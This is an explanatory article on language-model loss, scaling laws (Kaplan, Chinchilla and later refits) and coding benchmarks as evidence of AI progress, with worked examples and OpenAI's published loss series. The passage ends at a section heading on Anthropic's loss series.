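# Falling language-model loss and saturated coding benchmarks as evidence of continued AI progress

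## What is the argument, and what do its terms mean?

Large language models are computer programs that continue text. Given the opening of an email or a piece of software, they produce what is likely to come next, and products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Major investment and policy decisions depend on whether these models will keep improving, and many people look first to software development for evidence. Those who argue that AI systems will keep improving quickly at software work often cite two trends. First, models make smaller errors in predicting text as developers use more computation to train them, and the decline is regular enough to fit with a formula. Second, researchers keep having to write harder programming tests because the best models solve most of the problems in the old ones.

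### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often pieces of words. At every position in a text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers grade these probabilities by taking text that someone wrote and checking the probability the model gave to each actual next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and is graded on the probability it gives to "chocolate".

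The penalty for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, in units called nats. A model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.5 pays 0.69 nats. At 0.8 it pays 0.22, and at complete certainty it pays nothing. At 0.01 it pays 4.6, so a model that all but rules out the true word takes a heavy penalty. The average over all the tokens of a text is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss:

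$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is the token at position $i$, $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before it, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Lower is better.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, $e^{L}$. In a separate explainer, Raschka gives the example of a model that assigns every correct token a probability of 0.25. Its loss is ln 4, or about 1.39, and its perplexity is 4, roughly as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. "Log-perplexity", the term OpenAI prefers in its charts, is another name for the loss. The typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the true token is $e^{-L}$, which is 0.37 for a loss of 1.0 and 0.41 for a loss of 0.9. A drop of 0.1, though it looks small on a chart, therefore means that the model made the true token about 10% more likely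 on average.

The relevant measure is loss on held-out text, which the developers kept out of the training data, because loss on the training text can keep falling while the model merely memorises it. Held-out loss cannot reach zero on any realistic text because some choices are unpredictable. For example, a programmer might have called a variable `total` or `sum`, and nothing earlier in the file determines which. Formulas for the loss therefore usually include an irreducible loss, a floor that no model can go below, however large it is.

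A language model that predicts text can also be used to compress it. A token to which the model gives probability $p$ takes up about $-\log_2 p$ bits in an ideal compressed file, so better prediction makes the file shorter. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, describes model training as training a compressor on a very large body of data, and says that most of the abilities users see come from that compressor.

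### Why two losses often cannot be compared

A language model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Source code is repetitive and follows strict grammar, so a model may well predict it more easily than conversation, and a low loss on news articles does not guarantee a low loss on code. Models therefore cannot be ranked by comparing losses from different test sets. Even on the same text, the loss changes with how much preceding context the model may read.

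Loss per token can be misleading when models use different tokenizers. A tokenizer is the component that cuts text into tokens, and each developer can choose its own. Suppose one tokenizer cuts a 1,000-byte file (a byte is roughly one letter of English) into 250 tokens, and a model has an average loss of 0.9 nats per token, or 225 nats in total. Another tokenizer cuts the same file into 200 longer tokens, and a second model has an average loss of 1.0 nat per token, or 200 nats in total. The second model has a higher loss per token but predicted the file better.

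The usual remedy is to divide the total by something that the tokenizer cannot change. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion to bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

In the example, the first model scores 0.32 and the second 0.29, which puts them in the right order. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends the measure as independent of tokenization, and many researchers treat it that way.

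Bits per byte measures how well a model and its tokenizer together compress a text, but it is a less reliable measure of how much the model has learned when tokenizers differ. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) show this with untrained models in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*. An untrained model spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so its loss is ln $V$ per token. A larger vocabulary raises that loss but cuts the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects do not cancel out. On English web text, untrained models with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens get the best bits per byte, although they have learned no more than the others. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can at once give only the true distribution the best score, give identical predictions identical scores, and give all untrained models the same score.

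Comparisons of language-model loss are cleanest when the text and the tokenizer are the same for each model. This is occasionally possible even between companies. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who could compare one of his company's models directly with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use its test set. Suleyman calls that access a special case.

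### From prediction to working code

Developers make a modern model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. The result is the base model, and the losses discussed so far are usually those of base models. A base model continues text but is awkward to use, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model makes many attempts at a task and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Programming suits RL well because a computer can run the code and check it. Finally, developers put the model inside a harness, software that lets it open files, run commands and read error messages.

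Pachocki treats everything after pre-training as elicitation, meaning ways of drawing out abilities already latent in the base model. Raschka similarly says that pre-training supplies knowledge, later training gives access to it, and the harness lets the model apply it. On both accounts, the base model determines much of what is possible. Pachocki acknowledges that the line between pre-training and elicitation is blurrier in practice.

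Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations developers use to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer. Users can get better answers by using more of it, either by letting the model write out a longer chain of reasoning first, known as chain-of-thought reasoning, or by generating many independent attempts and keeping a good one. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower the loss, but Pachocki credits it with a drastic increase in what models can do, so a model's skill can rise while its loss stays the same.

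A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that are marked automatically. Each task gives the model a description and often some existing code to change. The model submits code, and a program runs it against tests the model has not seen. For example, if the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, the hidden tests might use a list of three numbers, a list of four and an empty list. Code that picks the middle element passes the first test but fails the second, because the median of four numbers lies halfway between the two middle ones. Most benchmarks then count the whole task as failed.

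The score is the pass rate, the share of tasks whose tests the model's code passes. Pass@1 is the pass rate when the model gets one attempt at each task, while pass@10 counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds. Microsoft AI's (2026) technical report on the model MAI-Thinking-1 charts the progress of RL by pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real open-source software. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers then turn to a harder one.

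### The argument and its assumptions

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A model's loss falls predictably as training compute grows.
2. A model with a lower loss has more skill, including skill at programming.
3. Models exhaust each coding benchmark, and then exhaust the harder one that replaces it.
4. Therefore the ability of AI systems to do software work will keep rising fast.

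The relation between loss and compute is well approximated by a power law, in which multiplying the compute by a fixed factor multiplies the loss above its floor by another fixed factor. If ten times the compute removed a fifth of that excess loss, the next tenfold increase would remove a fifth of what was left. Forecasting with such a formula, called a scaling law, requires assuming that the curve continues beyond the runs that produced it, which is not guaranteed. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling laws, that researchers often extrapolate from smaller training runs, and that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change the resulting law.

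The formula also doesn't include time. It gives the loss for a certain amount of compute, so yearly progress follows only if compute keeps multiplying rather than growing by equal amounts. Better methods can replace some of that growth by reaching the same loss with fewer operations. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, suggests reading the compute in the formula as "logical compute", an abstract amount of work that leaves out many details of how a developer carries it out. The practical burden can then shrink even where the formula stays the same. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom thezvi also quotes, adds a feedback loop in which better models come up with ideas that lower the loss further. In either case, continued progress requires growth in hardware, spending or efficiency.

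The link from loss to skill needs a different kind of support. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that error falls as a power law of compute, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities unexpectedly emerge as error falls. They hold that evidence could refute the weak hypothesis but not the strong one, which makes no exact predictions about which abilities will appear or when. The argument about software falls between the two because it names an ability but still has to assume that the past relation between loss and programming skill will hold at losses nobody has reached. It also assumes that the average loss over all tokens is informative about the few tokens that decide whether a program works. One wrong comparison sign can break a 500-token program while barely affecting the average.

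Saturated coding benchmarks are evidence of continued progress only if the high scores come from skill and not from contamination, the presence of the problems or their solutions in the training data. Each successor benchmark must also be harder in a way that matters for software work. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out a further problem, which is that scores on a new benchmark are not comparable with scores on the old one, so they don't form a long-term trend.

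The conclusion also assumes that ability on benchmark tasks carries over to software developers' work. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observes that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained and easily verified tasks, whereas workplace tasks depend on one another, involve other people and may have no agreed standard of success.

Falling loss and rising benchmark scores could also have partly separate causes. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better harnesses can all raise a coding score without changing the base model's loss. If they account for most of the benchmark gains, the smooth curve of loss against compute gives little reason to expect those gains to continue, even if every claim about the past is correct.

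### Who relies on it, and who doubts it

Pachocki relies mainly on the loss. He expects further transformative capabilities as it falls, and he wants developers to agree on limits tied to it. He published this proposal together with a series of OpenAI's own losses on a fixed set of its code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses those losses for the evaluation group METR. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI development, relies on coding benchmarks. Witkin, a critic of such forecasts, reports in *Against the METR graph* that the organisation has called one of METR's measures the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. That measure is the length of the software tasks that models can complete.

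According to *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling gives poor returns and that progress will stall fairly soon unless a new method or AI-assisted research prevents it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not performance on actual tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a reply to excitement over METR's chart, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the chart uses a success threshold of only 50% and covers only software tasks, and that nobody knows whether its curve will continue.

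## How does a language model's loss depend on compute?

The evidence that loss falls predictably as training compute grows comes mainly from two sets of experiments, which OpenAI published in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022. Each group trained many small models, fitted formulas to their losses and used the formulas to plan much larger models. Both found power laws, but they gave developers very different advice about how to use a given amount of compute.

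The compute for a training run depends on the size of the model and the amount of text. Size means the number of parameters, $N$, which are the adjustable numbers inside the model that training sets. The amount of text is the number of tokens, $D$. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token:

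$$C \approx 6ND$$

A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of text.

### The power laws of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The training text, about 23 billion tokens, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

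They studied one limit at a time. To isolate model size, they gave every model ample text and trained it until it had almost stopped improving. To isolate data, they trained a large model on subsets as small as 22 million tokens and stopped each run when its held-out loss stopped falling. For compute, they looked for the lowest loss that a model of any size could reach on a given budget. Each limit produced its own power law:

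$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Compute here is in petaflop/s-days, each of which is $8.64\times10^{19}$ operations. The large constants depend on the tokenizer and have no deeper meaning. The exponents determine how quickly the loss falls, and they are small. Multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the loss by 16%, multiplying the text by ten cuts it by 20%, and multiplying the compute by ten, if it is used as efficiently as possible, cuts it by 11%.

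The compute law held over a 100-million-fold range of compute, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of it bending at the upper end. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of the network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, fell in parallel with loss on the web pages.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended putting most new compute into model size. The best size grew as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is training compute, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on about twice as much text. The paper also recommended stopping training early, when the loss was still about 10% above the level the model would eventually reach.

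### Chinchilla and the change of advice

Many developers followed this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both were trained on only about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues asked whether smaller models trained on more text would have done better. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between model size and the amount of training text.

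In one, they trained each model size for four different lengths of time and noted, at 1,500 levels of compute, which run had the lowest loss. The best size grew as $C^{0.50}$. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Models that were too small or too large for the budget did worse, so a plot of loss against size had a valley, and they located its lowest point by fitting a parabola. That gave an exponent of 0.49. The remaining method was to fit one formula to all the final losses:

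$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the irreducible loss, which is the entropy of the text. The term with $N$ is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the loss added by training it on limited text. Their sum is the reducible loss. The published constants are $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

The best split follows from the formula with a little calculus. Substituting $D=C/6N$ and setting the derivative to zero gives

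$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

which is the point where a 1% larger model and 1% more text would lower the loss equally. It follows that the best $N$ grows as $C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, and Hoffmann and colleagues obtained an exponent of 0.46 this way. All three methods thus pointed to growing model and text at roughly equal rates. They found the same on a dataset of code from GitHub.

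Hoffmann and colleagues tested the advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. The formula predicts a lower loss for Chinchilla. Gopher has a size penalty of 0.05 nats and a data penalty of 0.25, for a loss of 1.99. Chinchilla's size penalty is higher, at 0.08, but its data penalty is only 0.16, for a loss of 1.94. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla's loss was also lower on every part of a large public text collection, but they gave this result less weight because its training data, four times the size of Gopher's, was more likely to include the test passages.

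### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues' error came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every model, so when they measured a loss partway through, the learning rate was still high. A shorter run with a schedule matched to its length would have reached a lower loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly traces the error to early stages of training, before the models had converged.

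Later experiments do not support this as the main cause.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced the 2020 law on two datasets and then corrected its set-up step by step. They reached excellent agreement with Chinchilla without carefully lowering the learning rate. The gap between the two laws came instead from the computation in the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up, and optimizer settings that need to change with model size. The warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues gave it 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens at their usual batch size, so a small model on a small budget would have spent its whole run warming up.

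Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding because the trend looked cleaner without it. This changes the count little for a large model but a great deal for a small one. One of the 2020 models, with two layers and a width of 128, has about 390,000 parameters without the embedding and 6.8 million with it. Doubling the width multiplies the smaller count by four but the full count by only about two. Leaving out the embedding therefore makes the best model size seem to grow much faster with compute than it really does among models this small. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with the 2020 counting rule and at the 2020 scale, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

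### A worked example

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, refitted the Chinchilla formula. The researchers did not have the original data, so they read each model's loss from the colour of its dot on a chart in the 2022 paper. Their fit to 240 models gave a higher floor, $E=1.8172$, with exponents of $\alpha=0.3478$ for model size and $\beta=0.3658$ for text, and constants of $A=482$ and $B=2{,}085$.

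The table shows the loss calculated with each set of constants for a series of models, from much smaller than Chinchilla to much larger. Each model has ten times as many parameters as the one before and is trained on ten times as much text, so it takes 100 times the compute. The reducible loss is in brackets.

| Compute (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, refit |
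|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 2.68 (0.99) | 2.63 (0.81) |
| 1/100 | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.18 (0.49) | 2.17 (0.36) |
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.94 (0.25) | 1.97 (0.16) |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.81 (0.12) | 1.89 (0.07) |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.75 (0.06) | 1.85 (0.03) |

With the published constants, a run with 100 times Chinchilla's compute halves the reducible loss but lowers the total loss by only 6%. With the refit constants, the reducible loss falls by more than half and the total by 4%.

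The two formulas nearly agree for the 7-billion-parameter model, which lies within the range of the experiments. They diverge at larger scales because their loss floors differ. The published constants predict a loss of 1.81 for the run with 100 times Chinchilla's compute, slightly below the refit's floor of 1.82. If the refit is right, no model of any size could reach that loss on this text. The refit's floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the amount of reducible loss Chinchilla had left is uncertain.

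The formula also shows why many developers no longer follow the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, that ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens uses as much training compute as Chinchilla but takes about a tenth as much compute to run. Its predicted loss is only 0.02 nats higher with the published constants, or 0.06 with the refit. These differences are rough estimates, because 2,000 tokens per parameter is far from Chinchilla's ratio.

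### Straight lines and diminishing returns

Scaling-law charts usually have logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. A power law without a floor is a straight line on such a chart, which makes progress look steady even though the returns to compute diminish. For example, with the 2020 exponent of 0.050, three successive tenfold increases in compute would lower a model's loss from 3.0 to 2.67, 2.38 and then 2.12. The reductions shrink slowly, from 0.33 to 0.29 to 0.26, but if the original run used one unit of compute, the increases add 9, 90 and 900 units. Halving the loss would take about a million times the original compute.

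A floor on the loss adds a second kind of slowing. In the table, the reducible loss with the published constants halves at every step, so it would lie close to a straight line on logarithmic axes. The total loss, which includes the floor, falls by 19%, 11%, 6% and 3%, so its line bends towards the horizontal. This bend would appear even if every new run matched the formula's prediction exactly.

Kaplan and colleagues left the floor out of their laws, but they knew that the loss had to level off because natural language is partly unpredictable, and they estimated where this would happen. Under their recommended allocation of compute, training text grows so slowly that the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two laws cross at about $10^4$ petaflop/s-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, though they warned that the numerical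 values could be off by a factor of ten either way. If text instead grows as $C^{0.5}$, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the limit set by the data law falls almost as fast as the loss predicted by the compute law, so the two cross at a much larger amount of compute. The match between this 1.7 and the published Chinchilla floor of 1.69 is probably a coincidence, since the two groups used different text and tokenizers.

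Using 100 times the compute cuts total loss by 6% but halves the reducible loss, which is the distance from the floor. A thought experiment from Kaplan and colleagues favours the second figure as a description of the gain. If someone added a string of random tokens to every test passage, no model could predict them, so every loss would rise by a constant. Every percentage improvement in total loss would shrink, although the models would be as good as before. The reducible loss would not change, but calculating it requires knowing the floor. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.25 nats with one set of constants and 0.16 with the other.

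### How a good fit can mislead

The published Chinchilla constants are inaccurate because of errors in fitting and rounding. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted them with a routine that adjusts the constants step by step until the fit stops improving. They averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the routine stopped too soon. One of the lead authors later confirmed this to Besiroglu and colleagues. The same mistake made the results look far too certain. The 2022 paper gives a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that a range so narrow would need about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

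These errors also affected the formula's estimate of the best split between parameters and training tokens. At the best split, $\alpha A/N^{\alpha}$ and $\beta B/D^{\beta}$ should be equal. For Chinchilla, the published constants give 0.028 and 0.046, so by those constants the model should have been smaller and trained on more text. They imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla used 20. With the refit constants, both expressions equal 0.028. The refit therefore supports the 2022 paper's central recommendation and makes the formula agree with the other two methods.

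Even a sound fit may not determine the individual constants precisely. In the refit, $B$ is 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. The error is large because a larger $B$ combined with a larger $\beta$ gives almost the same losses over the range of the data. Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where quite different models fit the same observations about equally well, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines this problem for scaling laws.

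The predicted loss also depends on which equation is fitted. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) discusses how tricky the fitting is and includes a toy simulation. Even a simple calculation shows one danger. Suppose the published Chinchilla formula were exactly true and a researcher had only the two smallest models in the table. A straight line through them on logarithmic axes, with no floor, predicts a loss of 1.78 for Chinchilla, where the formula gives 1.94. One step further, it predicts 1.45, well below the formula's floor. Two points can't show that the curve bends, and a few more might not either if the measurements are noisy.

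Fitting a parabola has a similar weakness, because under the Chinchilla formula the curve of loss against model size is slightly asymmetrical when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ. The parabola's lowest point can therefore be slightly off. Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the best model size grew a little more slowly at their highest budgets than a power law implies, and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

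A formula that fits its data closely can still be inaccurate far outside their range. In *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in one collection of training runs, but its error on the most distant runs was about three times its error within the fitted range. In a second collection, the ratio was about six. Another formula roughly halved the error within the range of the first collection but barely reduced it on the most distant runs. When both formulas were fitted to only a subset of the runs, the alternative was far more accurate than the Chinchilla formula on the most distant runs, which suggests that the choice of formula matters most when data are sparse.

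### When fresh text runs short

Each model in the Chinchilla experiments trained on less than one full pass through its dataset, so $D$ in the formula counts new tokens. If the supply of new text stops growing, a larger model can reduce only the size penalty. With 1.4 trillion tokens and the published constants, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.85, compared with Chinchilla's 1.94.

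Developers can train a model on the same text several times, but it may overfit, memorising that text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Kaplan and colleagues saw this in models of 300 million parameters trained on small subsets of their data. Held-out loss at first followed the curve for unlimited text, then rose. They estimated that avoiding overfitting requires the amount of text to grow as $N^{0.74}$, so a model eight times larger needs about five times as much text.

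*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as the same number of fresh tokens, and that the value of further passes then fell towards zero. Its version of the formula replaces $D$ with an effective amount of data, in which each new pass counts for less than the last. If four passes over 1.4 trillion tokens were worth 5.6 trillion fresh ones, Chinchilla's data penalty would fall from 0.16 to 0.11 nats. Repetition can therefore substitute for a few times more data, but not for the tenfold increase between rows of the table.

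The best split between parameters and training tokens also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bi and others, which found that developers with better text should use fewer tokens per parameter.

### Why the loss might follow a power law

Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theory for any of their scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws. A theory could give a reason to expect the curve to continue beyond the data, or show where it should stop.

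In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu derives parts of the loss from the network's structure. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width. The model has to represent many more features of text than the list has places, so the features overlap and interfere with one another, which is called superposition. Liu finds that this interference contributes a loss inversely proportional to the width. The layers act largely like a group of noisy estimators whose errors partly cancel when averaged, so another part of the loss is inversely proportional to the depth, or number of layers.

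These results fit the measured exponents fairly well. The number of parameters $N$ grows as the depth times the square of the width, so it grows as the cube of the width if a developer increases both in proportion. A loss proportional to one over the width is then proportional to $N^{-1/3}$, and the exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.34 in the published Chinchilla formula and the 0.35 in the refit. The match supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

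According to the overview *scaling laws*, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from measurable statistics of the text. If that is right, the exponent may differ between source code and web pages, and researchers would have to measure it separately for code.

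## Have the loss curves of the largest models flattened?

The models behind the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws are small by current standards, and companies usually keep the losses of their largest models secret. Three disclosures give a partial view. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. Journalists later reported that larger training runs were disappointing the companies that paid for them. In November 2026, OpenAI published a series of losses covering four years of its models, and Anthropic published its own series twelve days later.

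### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the developers forecast the model's loss. They trained a set of much smaller models by the same method and measured each one's final loss on the company's own source code, which they had kept out of the training data. They then fitted a power law with a floor to the results:

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+c$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $b$ is a negative exponent and $c$ is the irreducible loss. Each of the smaller models used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using partial results from it, and the final loss was very close to the curve.

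The floor matters when extrapolating this far. In the earlier example with the Chinchilla formula, a line without a floor was 0.16 nats too low after a hundredfold increase in compute, and OpenAI had to extrapolate over a ten-thousandfold increase.

The GPT-4 Technical Report is good evidence that the loss of OpenAI's models followed a power law up to GPT-4, although it is the company's own account of a single run. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, training data and compute secret, and its chart gives compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so nobody outside the company could repeat the fit or extend it to the next model. The forecast of GPT-4's loss from smaller models also relied on training GPT-4 in the same way as those models. A later model with different data or a different design could have a different curve.

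### The slowdown reports of late 2024

By December 2024, GPT-4 was 21 months old and the leading companies were mostly releasing mid-sized models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted that Google had released no new large model since announcing Gemini 1.0 Ultra a year earlier. Anthropic had promised on its website that Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model of its generation, would arrive that year, but had since removed the promise.

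Bloomberg reported that a coming version of Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations and that Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. The Information reported that OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, code-named Orion, improved on earlier models, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, disputed the idea that scaling had failed. According to Understanding AI, the firm said that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus, that the model had scaled as expected, and that Anthropic was using it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers during training. Anthropic charged five times as much for Claude 3 Opus's output as for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, so it had little reason to sell a large model if it could transfer most of that model's ability to a smaller one.

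None of these accounts gave a loss figure, and they were partly about different things. The press reports described how good the models seemed to people inside the companies. A scaling law predicts only the loss, so a model can match the prediction exactly and still disappoint.

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its loss became public in late 2026. On OpenAI's test set of internal code, GPT-4.5 has a loss of 0.876, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4. Loss had therefore kept falling, but the drop of 0.034 nats is less than half the 0.08 drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, so the result gives some support to both sides of the 2024 dispute.

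The loss fell by about 4%, which is also roughly what a scaling law with a floor predicts. The published Chinchilla formula gives about the same drop when compute grows tenfold from Chinchilla's level. This does not confirm the law, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without stating its training compute and the two losses come from different kinds of text. But a small improvement from a much larger run is not in itself a sign that the law no longer holds.

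### OpenAI's loss series

The longer record comes from OpenAI and appears in Pachocki's essay "Perplexity and Intelligence". He proposes using loss as a shared measure to limit the pace of AI development. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on it most to track its pre-training. He gives approximate values for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. More exact values for later models appear in two Chinese news reports on Anthropic's reply, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The last column of the table is $e^{-L}$, the typical probability the model gave the true next token.

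| Model | Date | Loss (nats per token) | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| o1 | late 2024 | 0.904 | 40.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 41.6% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 40.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48.1% |

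After falling quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss of OpenAI's releases hardly changed for almost three years. thezvi points out that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, has nearly the same loss as GPT-4. The clear exception is GPT-4.5, whose lower loss he attributes to its larger size, and the next models did not keep that gain. Loss began to fall again in early 2026 with GPT-5.3. The large drop came after GPT-5.5, which he says scores much like GPT-4.5. That would mean OpenAI's main line of models took until GPT-5.5 to match the loss the company had reached in early 2025.

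Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the series, excluding the unreleased model. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

The earlier line averages over two different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 nats between GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. That took at most 15 months, so the loss fell by at least 0.06 nats a year, about three times the slope of the fitted line. From GPT-4o to o3, it fell by only 0.002 nats in eleven months. The pace in 2026 is therefore far faster than during the plateau before it, but at most about two and a half times the pace from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

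Loss plotted by release date can flatten even if larger models would have done better. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimals, which suggests that they share a base model or have very similar ones. In that period OpenAI put much of its effort into reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning, neither of which lowers a base model's loss. The series therefore includes several releases with much the same base model, and only GPT-4.5 shows what a larger one could do at the time.

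Raschka reads the series as confirming his argument from the year before that pre-training was not plateauing. The evidence for 2026 supports him. The evidence for earlier years is mixed, because pre-training still had room to improve but the losses of the models OpenAI sold were nearly flat.

### Anthropic's loss series

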